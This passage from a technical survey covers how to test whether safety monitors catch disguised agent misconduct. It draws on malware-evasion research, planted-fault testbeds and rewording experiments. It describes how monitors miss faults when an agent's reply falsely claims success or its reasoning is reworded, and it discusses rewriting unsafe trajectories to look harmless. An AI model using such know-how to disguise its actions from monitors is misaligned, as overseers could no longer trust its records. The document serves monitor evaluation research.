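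The researchers behind *Tarallo* dealt with this by running each original program five times and each modified program five times. Let *B*ᵢ be the set of operating-system calls, with their parameters, that the original made on run *i*, and *B*′ⱼ the corresponding set for run *j* of the modified program. The modified program passes if

*B*₁ ∩ … ∩ *B*₅ ⊆ *B*′₁ ∪ … ∪ *B*′₅

Every call the original program made on all five runs must appear in at least one of the modified program's five runs. The comparison excludes any runs of the original that recorded nothing. If the original made a call on only some runs, its absence from the modified program does not count as damage.

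By this test, 89% of the modified programs kept their function. *Tarallo* calls this a lower bound because some of the remaining failures may be ordinary variation. But the test can also pass programs that no longer work, so the true share could be lower than 89% as well as higher. Suppose a piece of ransomware encrypts files on three of its five runs, and on the other two the recording ends before it starts encrypting. The encryption calls are then not common to all five runs, so a modified version that never encrypts anything can pass. A modified program can also pass by making half of the required calls on one run and the other half on another, even if the harm needs all of them in the same run.

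The earlier study *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* (2017) compared 18,000 programs before and after modification and reported that all of them kept their function. Apart from the added calls, each modified program had to make the same calls as the original, in the same order and with the same return values. It is surprising that every pair matched if malware varies as much as *Tarallo* reports. The programs may have been unusually stable, but that is hard to tell without repeat runs of the originals.

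*PhantomCall* takes a third approach and measures how much the originals vary between runs. The researchers ran each original twice and the modified version once. They then counted how many calls they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run's record into another's, and divided by the length of the longer record to get a distance between 0 and 1. They set a threshold that 99.5% of the pairs of original runs fell below, and a modified program failed if its distance from the original reached it.

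Of 1,706 evasive samples, 147 (8.6%) failed. Of these, 64 behaved too differently from their originals. The other 83 made fewer than 20 calls, although their originals had made at least 20 on both runs.

Such a distance is flawed because it gives every call the same weight. If a program makes 2,000 calls and its harm depends on 20 of them, losing those 20 produces a distance of only 0.01, easily within the normal variation of many programs. All the programs tested against a given classifier setting also share one threshold, so a few erratic programs can make the test more lenient for the stable ones.

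### Harm that a recording does not show

*Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (2021) gives the example of a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. After modification, it might still install itself permanently but no longer log any keystrokes. Comparing the two versions' behaviour could catch this failure, but only if the test includes some typing. Otherwise neither version logs anything, and the two records may match. The study itself assumed that its modified malware worked and left testing that to future work.

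The same difficulty applies to any harm that depends on a date, a particular victim or an instruction from the attacker. In the *MAB-Malware* experiments, the sandbox sent all network traffic to a simulated service, which prevented the malware from infecting other machines. But a program that depends on commands from its operator would receive none, so the test could not show whether it would still have executed them.

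Even real, unmodified malware may show no harmful behaviour. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) discusses recordings of malware that contain no malicious behaviour, using the WannaCry ransomware as its case study. It also describes a harmless game launcher that either downloaded files or started the game when run on users' own computers. The game never started in either of the study's two sandboxes, because imitating a real user is difficult.

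Longer recordings may not help much. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites a finding that the amount of code malware executes levels off after about two minutes. Code triggered by an outside event won't run until that event occurs, however long the recording is.

Some malware is also designed to resist analysis while it runs. Suo et al. (2025) tested tools that analyse running Android apps and found that none dealt effectively with apps that had such defences. The share of an app's code that the tools could run fell most sharply between apps with no such defences and apps with one to five.

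Researchers often respond by leaving out programs that do little in the sandbox. *PhantomCall*, for example, includes only samples whose originals made at least 20 calls on both runs. This prevents a program from passing merely because neither version did anything, but the functional rate then applies only to malware that is active under observation. The exclusions can be large. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) reports that all 6,037 of its samples still worked after modification, but that figure excludes non-functional samples, which apparently made up more than 90% of the original collection.

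A more direct test is to check whether the sample still does harm. *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack* ran a modified copy of WannaCry and confirmed that it still encrypted files while the classifier labelled it harmless. This is stronger evidence than a matching list of calls, but it covers only one program, whose harm is well known and easy to see.

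## When is a rewritten agent trajectory still unsafe?

Researchers can run a modified program to check whether it still works, but an agent trajectory is only a record of a past run. When a language model rewrites that record to look more harmless, the new version describes events that never happened. The tester then has to determine whether those events could have happened and whether they would still have caused harm.

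The four constraints from malware research help determine whether a rewritten trajectory is still unsafe, but only by analogy, because Pierazzi and colleagues did not write about agents. Some researchers who deliberately create faulty or unsafe runs follow rules that resemble parts of the framework. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) plants known faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) generate unsafe runs to train guard models. In the table, the third column gives the analogy, and the last column gives the nearest rule that these researchers apply.

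| Constraint | For a program | For a trajectory, by analogy | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change automatically | The change affects only what the agent itself writes | Zheng and colleagues allow planted instructions only in tool results |
| Preserved semantics | The program gives the same results on a suite of tests | The recorded actions still do the original harm | Mohammadi replays every altered run |
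| Plausibility | A person would take the program for an ordinary one | This agent might well produce this run | Huang and colleagues score each run for consistency and rationality |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The disguise survives simple clean-up | The disguise and the evidence of harm both survive logging and summarising | Mohammadi notes whether each fault reaches the monitor |

### What may change and what must survive

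An agent writes its reasoning, tool calls and final reply, while the user writes the request and the environment produces the tool results. A test of whether an agent could hide its own misconduct should therefore change only the agent's parts. If the rewriting model also turns a "permission denied" into a success, or deletes a warning from a server's response, the agent could not have produced the resulting record. Changing the request is just as bad, because it can make the run less harmful instead of only making it look less harmful. For example, an agent that sends a confidential file to a contractor does less wrong if the rewritten request gives it permission to share the file.

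The agent can influence tool results indirectly, such as by opening a different file or by writing a note and reading it later, but only through tool calls that also appear in the record. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page or an email controls only that piece of text. Zheng and colleagues therefore use software to reject a run if the planted instructions appear in the user's request instead of a tool result.

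Preserved harm is harder to define. If the agent emails a customer list to an outside address in the original run, the test should check who ends up with the list in the rewritten run, not whether the tool calls match. Uploading the list to a public website causes much the same leak with different calls. If the agent sends the same email with an empty attachment, there is no leak, even though the calls look similar.

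Some misconduct leaves no damage to check for. If the support agent refunds the right amount but skips the required eligibility check, the outcome is still correct for both the customer and the company. Mohammadi calls such faults silent and those that change the outcome loud. Before rewriting a trajectory, a tester has to decide whether to preserve a bad outcome or a broken rule, since a rewrite can easily keep one and lose the other.

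A run can be safe even if its record contains something dangerous, such as a malicious request. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user tells an agent to ignore verified data and publish a claim that a company is under investigation for fraud. The agent publishes only the verified figures, so the correct label is safe. A model told to make an unsafe run look better could easily produce a run like this one, and a monitor would be correct to label it safe.

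Plausibility matters more for trajectories than for malware. An attacker can send an odd-looking program as long as it works, but nobody submits a trajectory by hand. The agent has to generate it, so a monitor's failure on a run that the agent would never produce is not much of a risk, unless someone can train or instruct the agent to behave that way. (Tests in which a different model writes the run are open to doubt for this reason.)

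The last constraint is how the record is processed before the monitor reads it. A disguise in the agent's prose, for example, never reaches Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code. Other systems shorten the record. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compresses a long trajectory into a small set of numbers, but it also gives the full record to the model that makes the decision, because compression loses details that may matter. *DRAFT* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also describes summarising before judging as lossy.

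The evidence of harm in a trajectory has to remain after both the disguise and any processing done before the monitor reads it. If a summary leaves out the step where the agent sent the file, even a good monitor will miss the leak, and the miss reflects a flaw in the summary rather than in the monitor.

### Why editing the text is not enough

Changing a tool call may make its recorded result false. Suppose the original run refunds €300 for an order when the policy allows only €270. A rewriting model changes the refund to €320, which is more than the order total, but leaves the line "refund successful". The refund tool in Mohammadi's simulated support desk rejects any amount above the order total, so the edited record shows a harm that could not have happened in that environment. The rewriting model could also predict a new result to match the new call, but a prediction isn't evidence of what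 the tool would have done.

Replay settles the matter. The tester resets the environment to its initial state *E*, makes the rewritten calls *c*′ in order, and records the actual results *o*′ and the final state *s*′:

run(*E*, *c*′) = (*o*′, *s*′)

The rewritten trajectory is a valid test if its record contains *o*′ and it meets a harm condition *h*(*c*′, *s*′) fixed in advance. The condition must consider the calls *c*′ as well as the final state *s*′, because a skipped check appears only in the calls. For leaks, the final state must include what outsiders received. The harm condition serves the same purpose for agents as the test suite Υ does for programs.

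Replay shows what the calls do, but not whether the agent would have made them. If the third call returns something new, a real agent might do something different at the fourth. To check this, the tester would have to hand control back to the agent at the changed step, probably several times, since agents vary from run to run.

The value of replay also depends on the environment. If the tools are simulated, replay confirms only what the simulator would have returned. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) surveys earlier agent evaluations and shows how much their environments differ. SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage and monitoring, uses synthetic tool data with no real service behind it. CVE-Bench runs real web applications with known vulnerabilities and checks whether an attack on them worked. HarnessSecurity-Bench runs six real coding harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and checks the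 results from outside the agent's workspace.

Harm can also shrink without disappearing, and a yes-or-no condition would not register the reduction. Research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, provides some evidence of such losses. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that bypassing safeguards cut models' accuracy on questions with known answers by up to 92%, though some attacks reduced it very little. More capable models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. However, a variant of Opus 4.6 lost 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task.

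These figures describe models' answers, not rewritten trajectories, so they don't show how much less harm a disguised run does. They do suggest that a tester should measure the remaining harm, for example by counting the leaked records or the money lost. The tester shouldn't assume that a disguised run does all the original damage or, at least for strong models, that disguise greatly reduces the damage.

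### Faults with a clean parent

Mohammadi's testbed is small, but it shows what replay makes possible. It simulates a support desk with seven tools and a written refund procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and then reply. A fixed script follows the procedure correctly in six kinds of case, such as full-price refunds, late requests and orders already refunded.

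A second program then makes one edit to the script's list of calls and replays the list in a fresh copy of the environment, so the environment produces every tool result and nobody writes one by hand. For example, if the edit makes the agent ask for the policy on an invented product, the lookup fails and the record contains the failure. The environment will issue a refund even if the agent skips the eligibility check, as a real payment service would, because otherwise an edit could not produce that fault.

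The program made each faulty run from a correct one, called its clean parent. The full set of 400 trajectories has 100 clean ones and 50 for each of six fault types.

| Fault | The one edit | Is the outcome still correct? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that does not exist | Yes | No |
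| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without confirming eligibility | Only if a full refund was due | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds more than the check authorised | No | No |
| Early stop | Stops before acting and sends a holding message | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false statement to the reply | Yes | Yes |

These are mostly mistakes rather than sabotage, and nobody tried to disguise them. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how to measure a monitor, but little about how well monitors detect disguised unsafe behavior.

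For a faulty run τ with clean parent τ₀, let *y*(τ) be 1 if the monitor flags the run and 0 if it does not. Paired discrimination over *n* pairs is

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ [*y*(τ) − *y*(τ₀)]

A perfect monitor scores +1. A monitor that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random scores about 0. Mohammadi had verdicts on both members of 251 of the 300 pairs. Of the five monitors tested, three used the same 14-billion-parameter open model (Qwen2.5), one used an 8-billion-parameter model (Llama 3.1), and one was a set of eight hand-written rules.

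| Monitor | Loud faults caught | Silent faults caught | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, request and reply only | 84% | 45% | 33% | +0.163 |
| 14B, told to check every step | 98% | 77% | 0% | +0.829 |
| 14B, majority of three such checks | 96% | 76% | 1% | +0.813 |
| 8B, told to check every step | 100% | 98% | 100% | −0.012 |
| Eight rules | 100% | 43% | 0% | +0.602 |

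The reply-only monitor can't distinguish four of the six fault types from the clean parent run, because the reply is identical in both. Its expected paired discrimination on these types is zero, whichever model it uses, yet it still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. Without the last two columns, the monitor would look fairly useful, because it catches 84% of the faults that changed the outcome.

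The monitor tended to flag certain kinds of case whether or not anything had gone wrong. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent passed on a late request, a non-refundable item or another customer's order. Faults that occur only in refund cases therefore had high catch rates. With pairing, the 84% catch rate for loud faults becomes +0.393, and the 45% for silent faults becomes +0.048.

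Subtracting the overall false positive rate from the overall recall would still have overstated how well the monitor detects faults, giving 28 points (61% − 33%) instead of the paired figure of 16. Refund cases contain a large share of the faults, and the monitor flags those cases most often even when they are clean, so the overall false positive rate is too low a baseline.

Paired discrimination was also steadier than recall. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model but a newer version of the software that runs it. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, recall fell from 34–76% to 20–26% on the same input, and the number of clean runs flagged fell from 33 to 23. Paired discrimination on those faults was zero both times.

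When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It had both more information and a different instruction, so Mohammadi later varied the two separately. A monitor that read every step but was told to judge only the reply scored +0.69 on these faults, compared with +1.00 for the one told to check the steps. The monitor needed to see the steps, but the instruction also affected its score.

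The step-checking monitor was poor at catching invented promises, with a paired discrimination of only +0.18. Of the four false statements, it caught one, about a voucher, all 8 times, but caught any of the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, but the record shows no cancellation. The monitor checked all six steps, found each one correct, and reported no fault with a confidence of 0.92.

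Zero false alarms in 100 clean runs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 500 of 10,000 runs (5%) are faulty. The step-checking monitor would flag about 428 of them, and its precision would be 1.00 if it raised no false alarms. But zero in 100 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 3.6%, or about 344 of the 9,500 clean runs, which would lower the precision to 428/(428 + 344), about 0.55. The reply-only monitor, at its observed rates, would flag about 306 faulty runs and 3,135 clean ones, for a precision of 0.09. A tester would need about 740 clean runs with no false alarms to show, by the same method, that the step-checking monitor's precision is at least 0.9.

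The 8B model is the clearest example of why recall needs a control. It had the highest recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories, but it could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

Larger models can also flag most harmless plans as risky. Huang and colleagues' test set, Pre-Exec Bench, contains 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. GPT-5 flagged 99% of the risky plans but classified only 42.5% of all plans correctly, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the harmless ones.

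### How guard-model datasets check their unsafe runs

Mohammadi could write the whole environment as ordinary code because it has only seven tools. Researchers who train guard models want runs that involve thousands of tools and can't build a working version of each tool, so they use language models to generate the runs and then try to filter out the bad ones.

| | Tool results | Source of the unsafe step | Check |
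|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | Written by a coded environment | One edit to a correct run | Replay and automated tests |
| Zheng and colleagues | Mostly written by a language model | A plan with exactly one unsafe step | Rules, then scores from the same language model |
| Huang and colleagues, training data | None, because the samples are plans | A risk added to a harmless plan | Scores from a trained model |
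| Huang and colleagues, test set | None, because the samples are plans | A risk added to a harmless plan | Unanimous approval by three reviewers |

StepGen, Zheng and colleagues' generator, first writes a plan with one unsafe step and then produces the run step by step. Templates supply the results of predictable tools such as calculators, and the language model GLM-5.1 makes up the others. StepGen also creates two safe versions of each unsafe run, keeping every step before the risky one unchanged. In one version the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the danger and looks for a safe way to continue. These versions are similar to clean parents, but everything after the shared steps may differ from the unsafe run, so a monitor could respond to something other than the unsafe step.

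Each group of runs must pass two checks. First, a set of rules confirms that the format is valid, that each argument comes from the source given in the plan, that the agent took the unsafe step, and that any planted instructions are in a tool result. GLM-5.1 then scores the group from 0 to 3 on each of six questions, such as whether the step labelled unsafe is the unsafe one and whether the tool results look genuine. To pass, a group needs at least 14 of the 18 points and no zeros.

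In one batch of 5,250 groups, 5,048 (96.2%) passed the rule check, but only 1,630 (31.0%) also passed the check on meaning. The format is evidently much easier to get right than the meaning. Similarly, most altered Android apps in earlier tests installed, but many no longer behaved like the originals.

The 31% is not a functional rate, though, because nobody measured how often GLM-5.1's scores were right. The same model planned the runs, played the agent, made up most of the tool results, labelled the steps and scored the finished product. If it consistently misunderstands what some tool does, the mistake can pass through every stage. The scoring rule also lets a group pass with 14 points when it gets only 1 out of 3 for whether the labelled step is the unsafe one and 1 out of 3 for whether the tool results look genuine, provided it gets full marks on everything else.

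For outside evidence, Zheng and colleagues tested the finished guard model on 100 runs from a separate NVIDIA dataset. People had labelled each run by what the agent did, not by whether someone had attacked it. The model was right on 82, so it evidently learned something about real misconduct from the generated data. With only 100 runs, its true accuracy could be from about 73% to 89%. They also note that this test does not directly check StepGen's labels.

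Huang and colleagues' generator, AuraGen, adds a risk to a harmless plan, for instance by changing one action or by replacing the middle of the plan and keeping the last action. Later actions may no longer make sense after an earlier one has changed, so they use a model trained to score each sample from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether each action follows from the ones before it and whether the added risk matches its intended category.

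The samples are plans, so they contain no tool results. They suit a monitor that reads plans before the agent acts, but the score is a guess about whether harm would follow, because there is no run to replay.

The scores were of limited use on their own. A guard model trained on unfiltered data identified the right type of risk 55.6% of the time. When Huang and colleagues kept only samples that scored above 2 on every criterion, the figure fell slightly, to 54.1%. It rose to 60.2% when they instead filtered the data with a small classifier, which used the five scores to imitate human reviewers' decisions about which samples to keep. The reviewers made those decisions during the construction of Pre-Exec Bench, so part of the gain may come from matching the preferences of the benchmark's reviewers.

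Pre-Exec Bench includes a pair of plans only if three reviewers independently found it plausible and coherent, with a correctly added risk. It makes sense to hold a test set to a stricter standard than training data. A model can still learn the overall pattern from training data that contains some invalid samples, but in a test, every harmless run labeled unsafe counts against a monitor that correctly passes it.

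Generated faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Wang and colleagues report that safe and unsafe runs are easier to separate in AuraGen's fully synthetic data than in ASSEBench and R-Judge, two test sets in which people labelled the model-written records by hand. One possible reason is that adding a risk automatically leaves traces that a guard model can learn to recognise instead of the risk.

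### Planted faults and an agent's own

For about half a century, software testers have planted known bugs in programs to see how many a set of tests would catch. Mohammadi takes this method, called mutation testing, as a model and acknowledges the standard objection that planted bugs may be a poor substitute for real ones. In 2014, Just and colleagues examined this objection for ordinary software.

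Some planted faults differed visibly from runs with a real model, because replay produces new tool results but keeps the scripted reply. In 75 of the faulty runs, the agent refunds the full order total, but its reply states the smaller amount it should have refunded. When Mohammadi had a real model drive the agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded. A monitor that read the steps therefore had an extra clue in those 75 runs. The clue probably made little difference, because the step-checking monitor also caught every skipped check where the two amounts agreed.

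The kinds of fault differed more. The planted set has equal numbers of all six types. When Qwen2.5 drove the agent through 60 cases, the rules and a check of the outcome found problems in 13, all of them early stops. The true number of faults may be higher, since neither check can detect a wrong tool or an invented promise.

The monitors also performed very differently on these runs. The step-checking monitor had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of the agent's own 13. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that read as if it had resolved the case. The planted early stops all ended with the same holding message, "I am looking into this and will get back to you," so the test set had no early stops with replies like these.

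The reply-only monitor caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs in which the checks had found no problem, while the step-checking monitor flagged 4 of those 47. The reply-only monitor's flag rate was 0.46 higher on the 13 than on the 47, and the step-checking monitor's was 0.38 higher. On the planted faults in the same later round of tests, paired discrimination was +0.15 for the reply-only monitor and +0.84 for the step-checking monitor.

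This shows that the large advantage on planted faults depended on which faults Mohammadi had planted. A tester could try to correct for this by weighting each fault type by how often it occurs in practice. Here that would have meant counting only early stops, which would have predicted a catch rate of 88%, when the actual rate was 46%. These results don't show that the reply-only monitor is better, because there were only 13 faulty runs, ten of them came from a single kind of case, the other 47 runs are not clean parents and may contain faults that the checks can't detect, and the same model both drove the agent and judged it.

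## Do monitors respond to what the agent did or to how it is worded?

Mohammadi's planted faults changed what the agent did, to see whether the monitor's verdict changed too. A tester can also keep the conduct the same, change only the wording, and check that the verdict stays the same. This is a form of metamorphic testing, a method that *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) traces to Chen and colleagues. The tester specifies how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, rather than the right output for each. For example, a tester may not know the ideal steering angle for a self-driving car in some street scene, but does know that a slight change in the light shouldn't alter it.

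The method suits monitors because ground truth is often missing. Nobody knows how many of the runs in real traffic are unsafe, and people disagree about borderline ones. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes consistency checks as the usual substitute when testers have no definitive answers. If *m*(τ) is the monitor's verdict on a trajectory τ, and τ′ is the reworded version, the flip rate over *n* pairs is

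flip rate = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*m*(τ) ≠ *m*(τ′)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. No labels are necessary. If both versions deserve the same verdict, a flip proves that the monitor was wrong on one of them, though not which.

A low flip rate proves much less, because a monitor that always answers "safe" has a flip rate of zero. The test therefore also needs a control, a change that should alter the verdict. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of change for language models. Paraphrasing a sentence should not affect the answer, but swapping two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, should reverse it. Paired discrimination serves the same purpose as a control because it counts only flags that appear when the fault does.

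Three things can vary in a test of this kind, and researchers have tested them on different material:

| What the test changes | Who usually chooses it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's instructions, such as its safety policy | The monitor's operator | Full agent trajectories |
| The surrounding context, such as retrieved documents | Often outsiders, such as website owners | Single requests and responses |
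| The account of the conduct, such as the agent's reasoning and reply | The agent | Single responses for safety, full trajectories for task success |

### Rewording the monitor's instructions

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested monitors that read a trajectory together with a written policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". The policy listed six kinds of unsafe conduct, such as sharing user data beyond what the user had authorised. A language model reworded the policy in three ways that should not change its meaning: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. Three people then compared each rewording with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and how serious conduct must be to count as unsafe. A rewording passed only if all three found all six points unchanged. About 97% passed at first,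 and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each monitor three times on the identical policy and trajectory and compared the verdicts in pairs. If the verdicts are unsafe, unsafe and safe, two of the three pairs disagree, so the variation for that trajectory is 2/3. They averaged this over all trajectories and subtracted it:

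excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − disagreement rate between identical runs

As a control, they also replaced a strict version of the policy with a lenient one covering the same six kinds of conduct. The first four monitors in the table are small, cheap models of the kind developers often use for this work, and GPT-5.6-sol is larger.

| Monitor | Identical runs that disagree | Excess flips, all three rewordings | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
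|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The study's headline figure is that equivalent rewording flips up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond ordinary variation. That figure is the DeepSeek result for moved exceptions, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The study also found a larger effect in Gemini, where restructured sentences flipped 10.4% of verdicts beyond ordinary variation.

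The subtraction matters a lot for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each rewording but nearly as many when nothing had changed. The subtraction may also remove too much. Weng and colleagues describe the majority of the three identical runs as the reference verdict, and a majority is more stable than a single run. If a monitor has a 10% chance of answering "unsafe" each time it reads a trajectory, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. If the researchers compared each reworded verdict with the majority, a rewording with no effect would get an excess of about −6 points on that trajectory. This would explain some of the negative figures, and the method could then hide small effects in monitors whose verdicts vary a lot.

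In the control, which switched the policy from strict to lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, so the monitors do respond to the policy. For every monitor, this switch changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording. Weng and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the monitors react to real and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Their conclusion fits slight changes of substance better. When the researchers softened "must not" to "should avoid", the four small monitors had excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1%, much like their response to rewording that changed nothing.

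Flips in the right direction can still be mistakes. Each trajectory from ASSEBench, one of the two test sets, has one human label under a strict standard and another under a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues call a trajectory clear if the two labels agree. A good monitor should seldom change its verdict on clear trajectories, yet switching to a lenient policy flipped between 30% and 68% of the small monitors' verdicts on them. The researchers wrote their own strict and lenient policies, though, and these may be further apart than the benchmark's two standards. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that models judging the safety of requests and responses mostly apply their own standard of safety, whatever policy they receive. The two results are compatible if monitors respond to how strict a policy sounds but are worse at applying its particular rules.

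Weng and colleagues also report that 18–43% of the small monitors' flips were on clear trajectories after an equivalent rewording. These flips include ordinary variation. Three of the five kinds of rewording were equivalent, and for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, 100 of the 150 trajectories with both labels were clear. If flips were spread evenly, 3/5 × 100/150 = 40% of them would fall in this group, and the reported shares for these two monitors are 31% and 43%. GPT-5.6-sol had a share of 31% with no excess flips. So the shares show that flips also happen on clear trajectories, but not that the rewording caused them. The excess flip rate on clear trajectories alone is better evidence of an effect, and it was 2.7% to 6.5% for the small monitors.

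Some rewordings may also have changed the policy slightly, despite the checks. One published example of a synonym substitution replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a manager can authorise the release of a customer's data without the customer's consent.

A monitor's excess flip rate is not very stable either. Under a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest rate of the four small monitors to the highest, at 6.1%. In later tests with the original policy, Gemini's rate fell from 10.4% to 2.1%, possibly because Google had updated the model. On 150 trajectories from ATBench, the four monitors' rates ranged from −0.9% to 3.0%. A developer would therefore need to repeat the test for the policy and model version in use.

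### Adding documents to the context

Many AI systems look up documents and attach them to the user's request before answering. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether harmless documents change the verdicts of guardrails, which are monitors that check a single request or response. They ran five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five Wikipedia passages attached to each request.

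The guardrails changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of requests (range 3% to 24%) and 8.4% of responses. These rates don't subtract the variation between identical runs, so the documents may not have caused all of the changes.

She and colleagues then used labels to find out which flips were mistakes. For the harmful requests, 72% of flips reversed a correct verdict. They had no labels for the responses, so they checked 150 of the response flips by hand and found that 64% were mistakes. On 1,569 harmless requests, the guardrails flipped at a similar rate, about 14%, but only a third of those flips were mistakes, and the rest corrected false alarms. Similar flip rates can therefore mean lower accuracy on one set of inputs and higher accuracy on another, and only labels can show which.

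Two remedies helped little. Giving the largest guardrail more time to reason cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points for requests and 1.5 points for responses. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips on requests in three of the five, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips were mistakes. A developer who tracked only the flip rate could have taken this for an improvement.

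It is unclear how far these results apply to agents. An agent's trajectory often contains many documents, because the agent reads files and web pages as it works. But a monitor can't ignore them, since a tool result may be the only evidence that the agent did something wrong.

### Rewording the account of the conduct

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased single responses from a language model and gave them to six guard models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Each guard model scores a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and scores below 0.5 are flagged. In one example, a guard model scored a plain refusal at 0.98 but scored another refusal, which mentioned "unsafe conversations", at 0.41. It would have flagged the second refusal, although both are harmless.

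The paper's flip rate is stricter than the one used for instructions and documents. A response counts as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so the rate rises with the number of paraphrases. Fewer than 1% of responses flipped when a guard model had confidently scored them as safe, compared with 36% to 75% when it had confidently scored them as unsafe. The confidently unsafe group was probably small, because its rates include 35.71%, which matches 5 out of 14. The paper's overall average weights each confidence group equally, regardless of size. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the average of 44.5% combines rates of 50%, 83.3% and 0.25%, so it doesn't mean that nearly half of all responses flipped.

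These figures also depend on whether the paraphrases kept their meaning. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote the paraphrases and also judged which ones were equivalent. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgment on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting a rating of 4 or more as equivalent. About 64% of the pairs the model accepted met that cutoff.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent. If 80% of the candidate paraphrases were faithful, about 96% of the accepted ones would be faithful at the same error rates. But a failed paraphrase is usually a near miss, which is harder to reject than an unrelated sentence. Even at 96%, about a third of sets of ten paraphrases would contain at least one with a changed meaning, and that one may be enough to count the response as flipped.

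*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter kind of check. A separate model estimates the probability that the original *x* entails the rewritten text *x*′, and the probability that *x*′ entails *x*. The rewrite passes only if the smaller of the two is above a threshold:

min(P(*x* entails *x*′), P(*x*′ entails *x*)) > threshold

Checking only whether the original entails the rewrite would miss omissions, because a full account entails a shorter one. For example, if a rewritten trajectory left out the step where the agent sent a private file, only checking whether the rewrite entails the original would catch it. Both checks compare only the text, so a rewritten trajectory would still need to be replayed.

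Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to be more consistent. For each set of *n* paraphrases with scores *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, they chose one target score *p̂* and trained the model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (1/*n*) Σ |*pᵢ* − *p̂*|

The training uses no human labels, so the choice of target is crucial. The obvious choice, the mean score, often gave the lowest flip rates, but partly because the models rated more responses safe. This is a milder version of the problem with a monitor that always answers "safe". The models' accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled responses fell by about 1%, and some no longer scored any test response as confidently unsafe.

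Pinneri and Louizos got better results with a more cautious target. They set it at the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores when a few scored much higher than the rest, at the 75th when a few scored much lower, and at the 40th otherwise. On average, this cut the flip rate by about 58% and raised accuracy by about 2.5%. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, for instance, rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

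The gains carried over only partly to styles not in the training data, such as legal language. Confidently unsafe responses flipped less often in all six models, but confidently safe ones flipped more often in three of them.

There is less evidence on how monitors respond to full trajectories when only the agent's account of its actions is reworded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that models judging whether a web agent had completed its task can be swayed by the agent's stated reasoning even when its actions are unchanged. The study did not test safety monitors, which look for different things.

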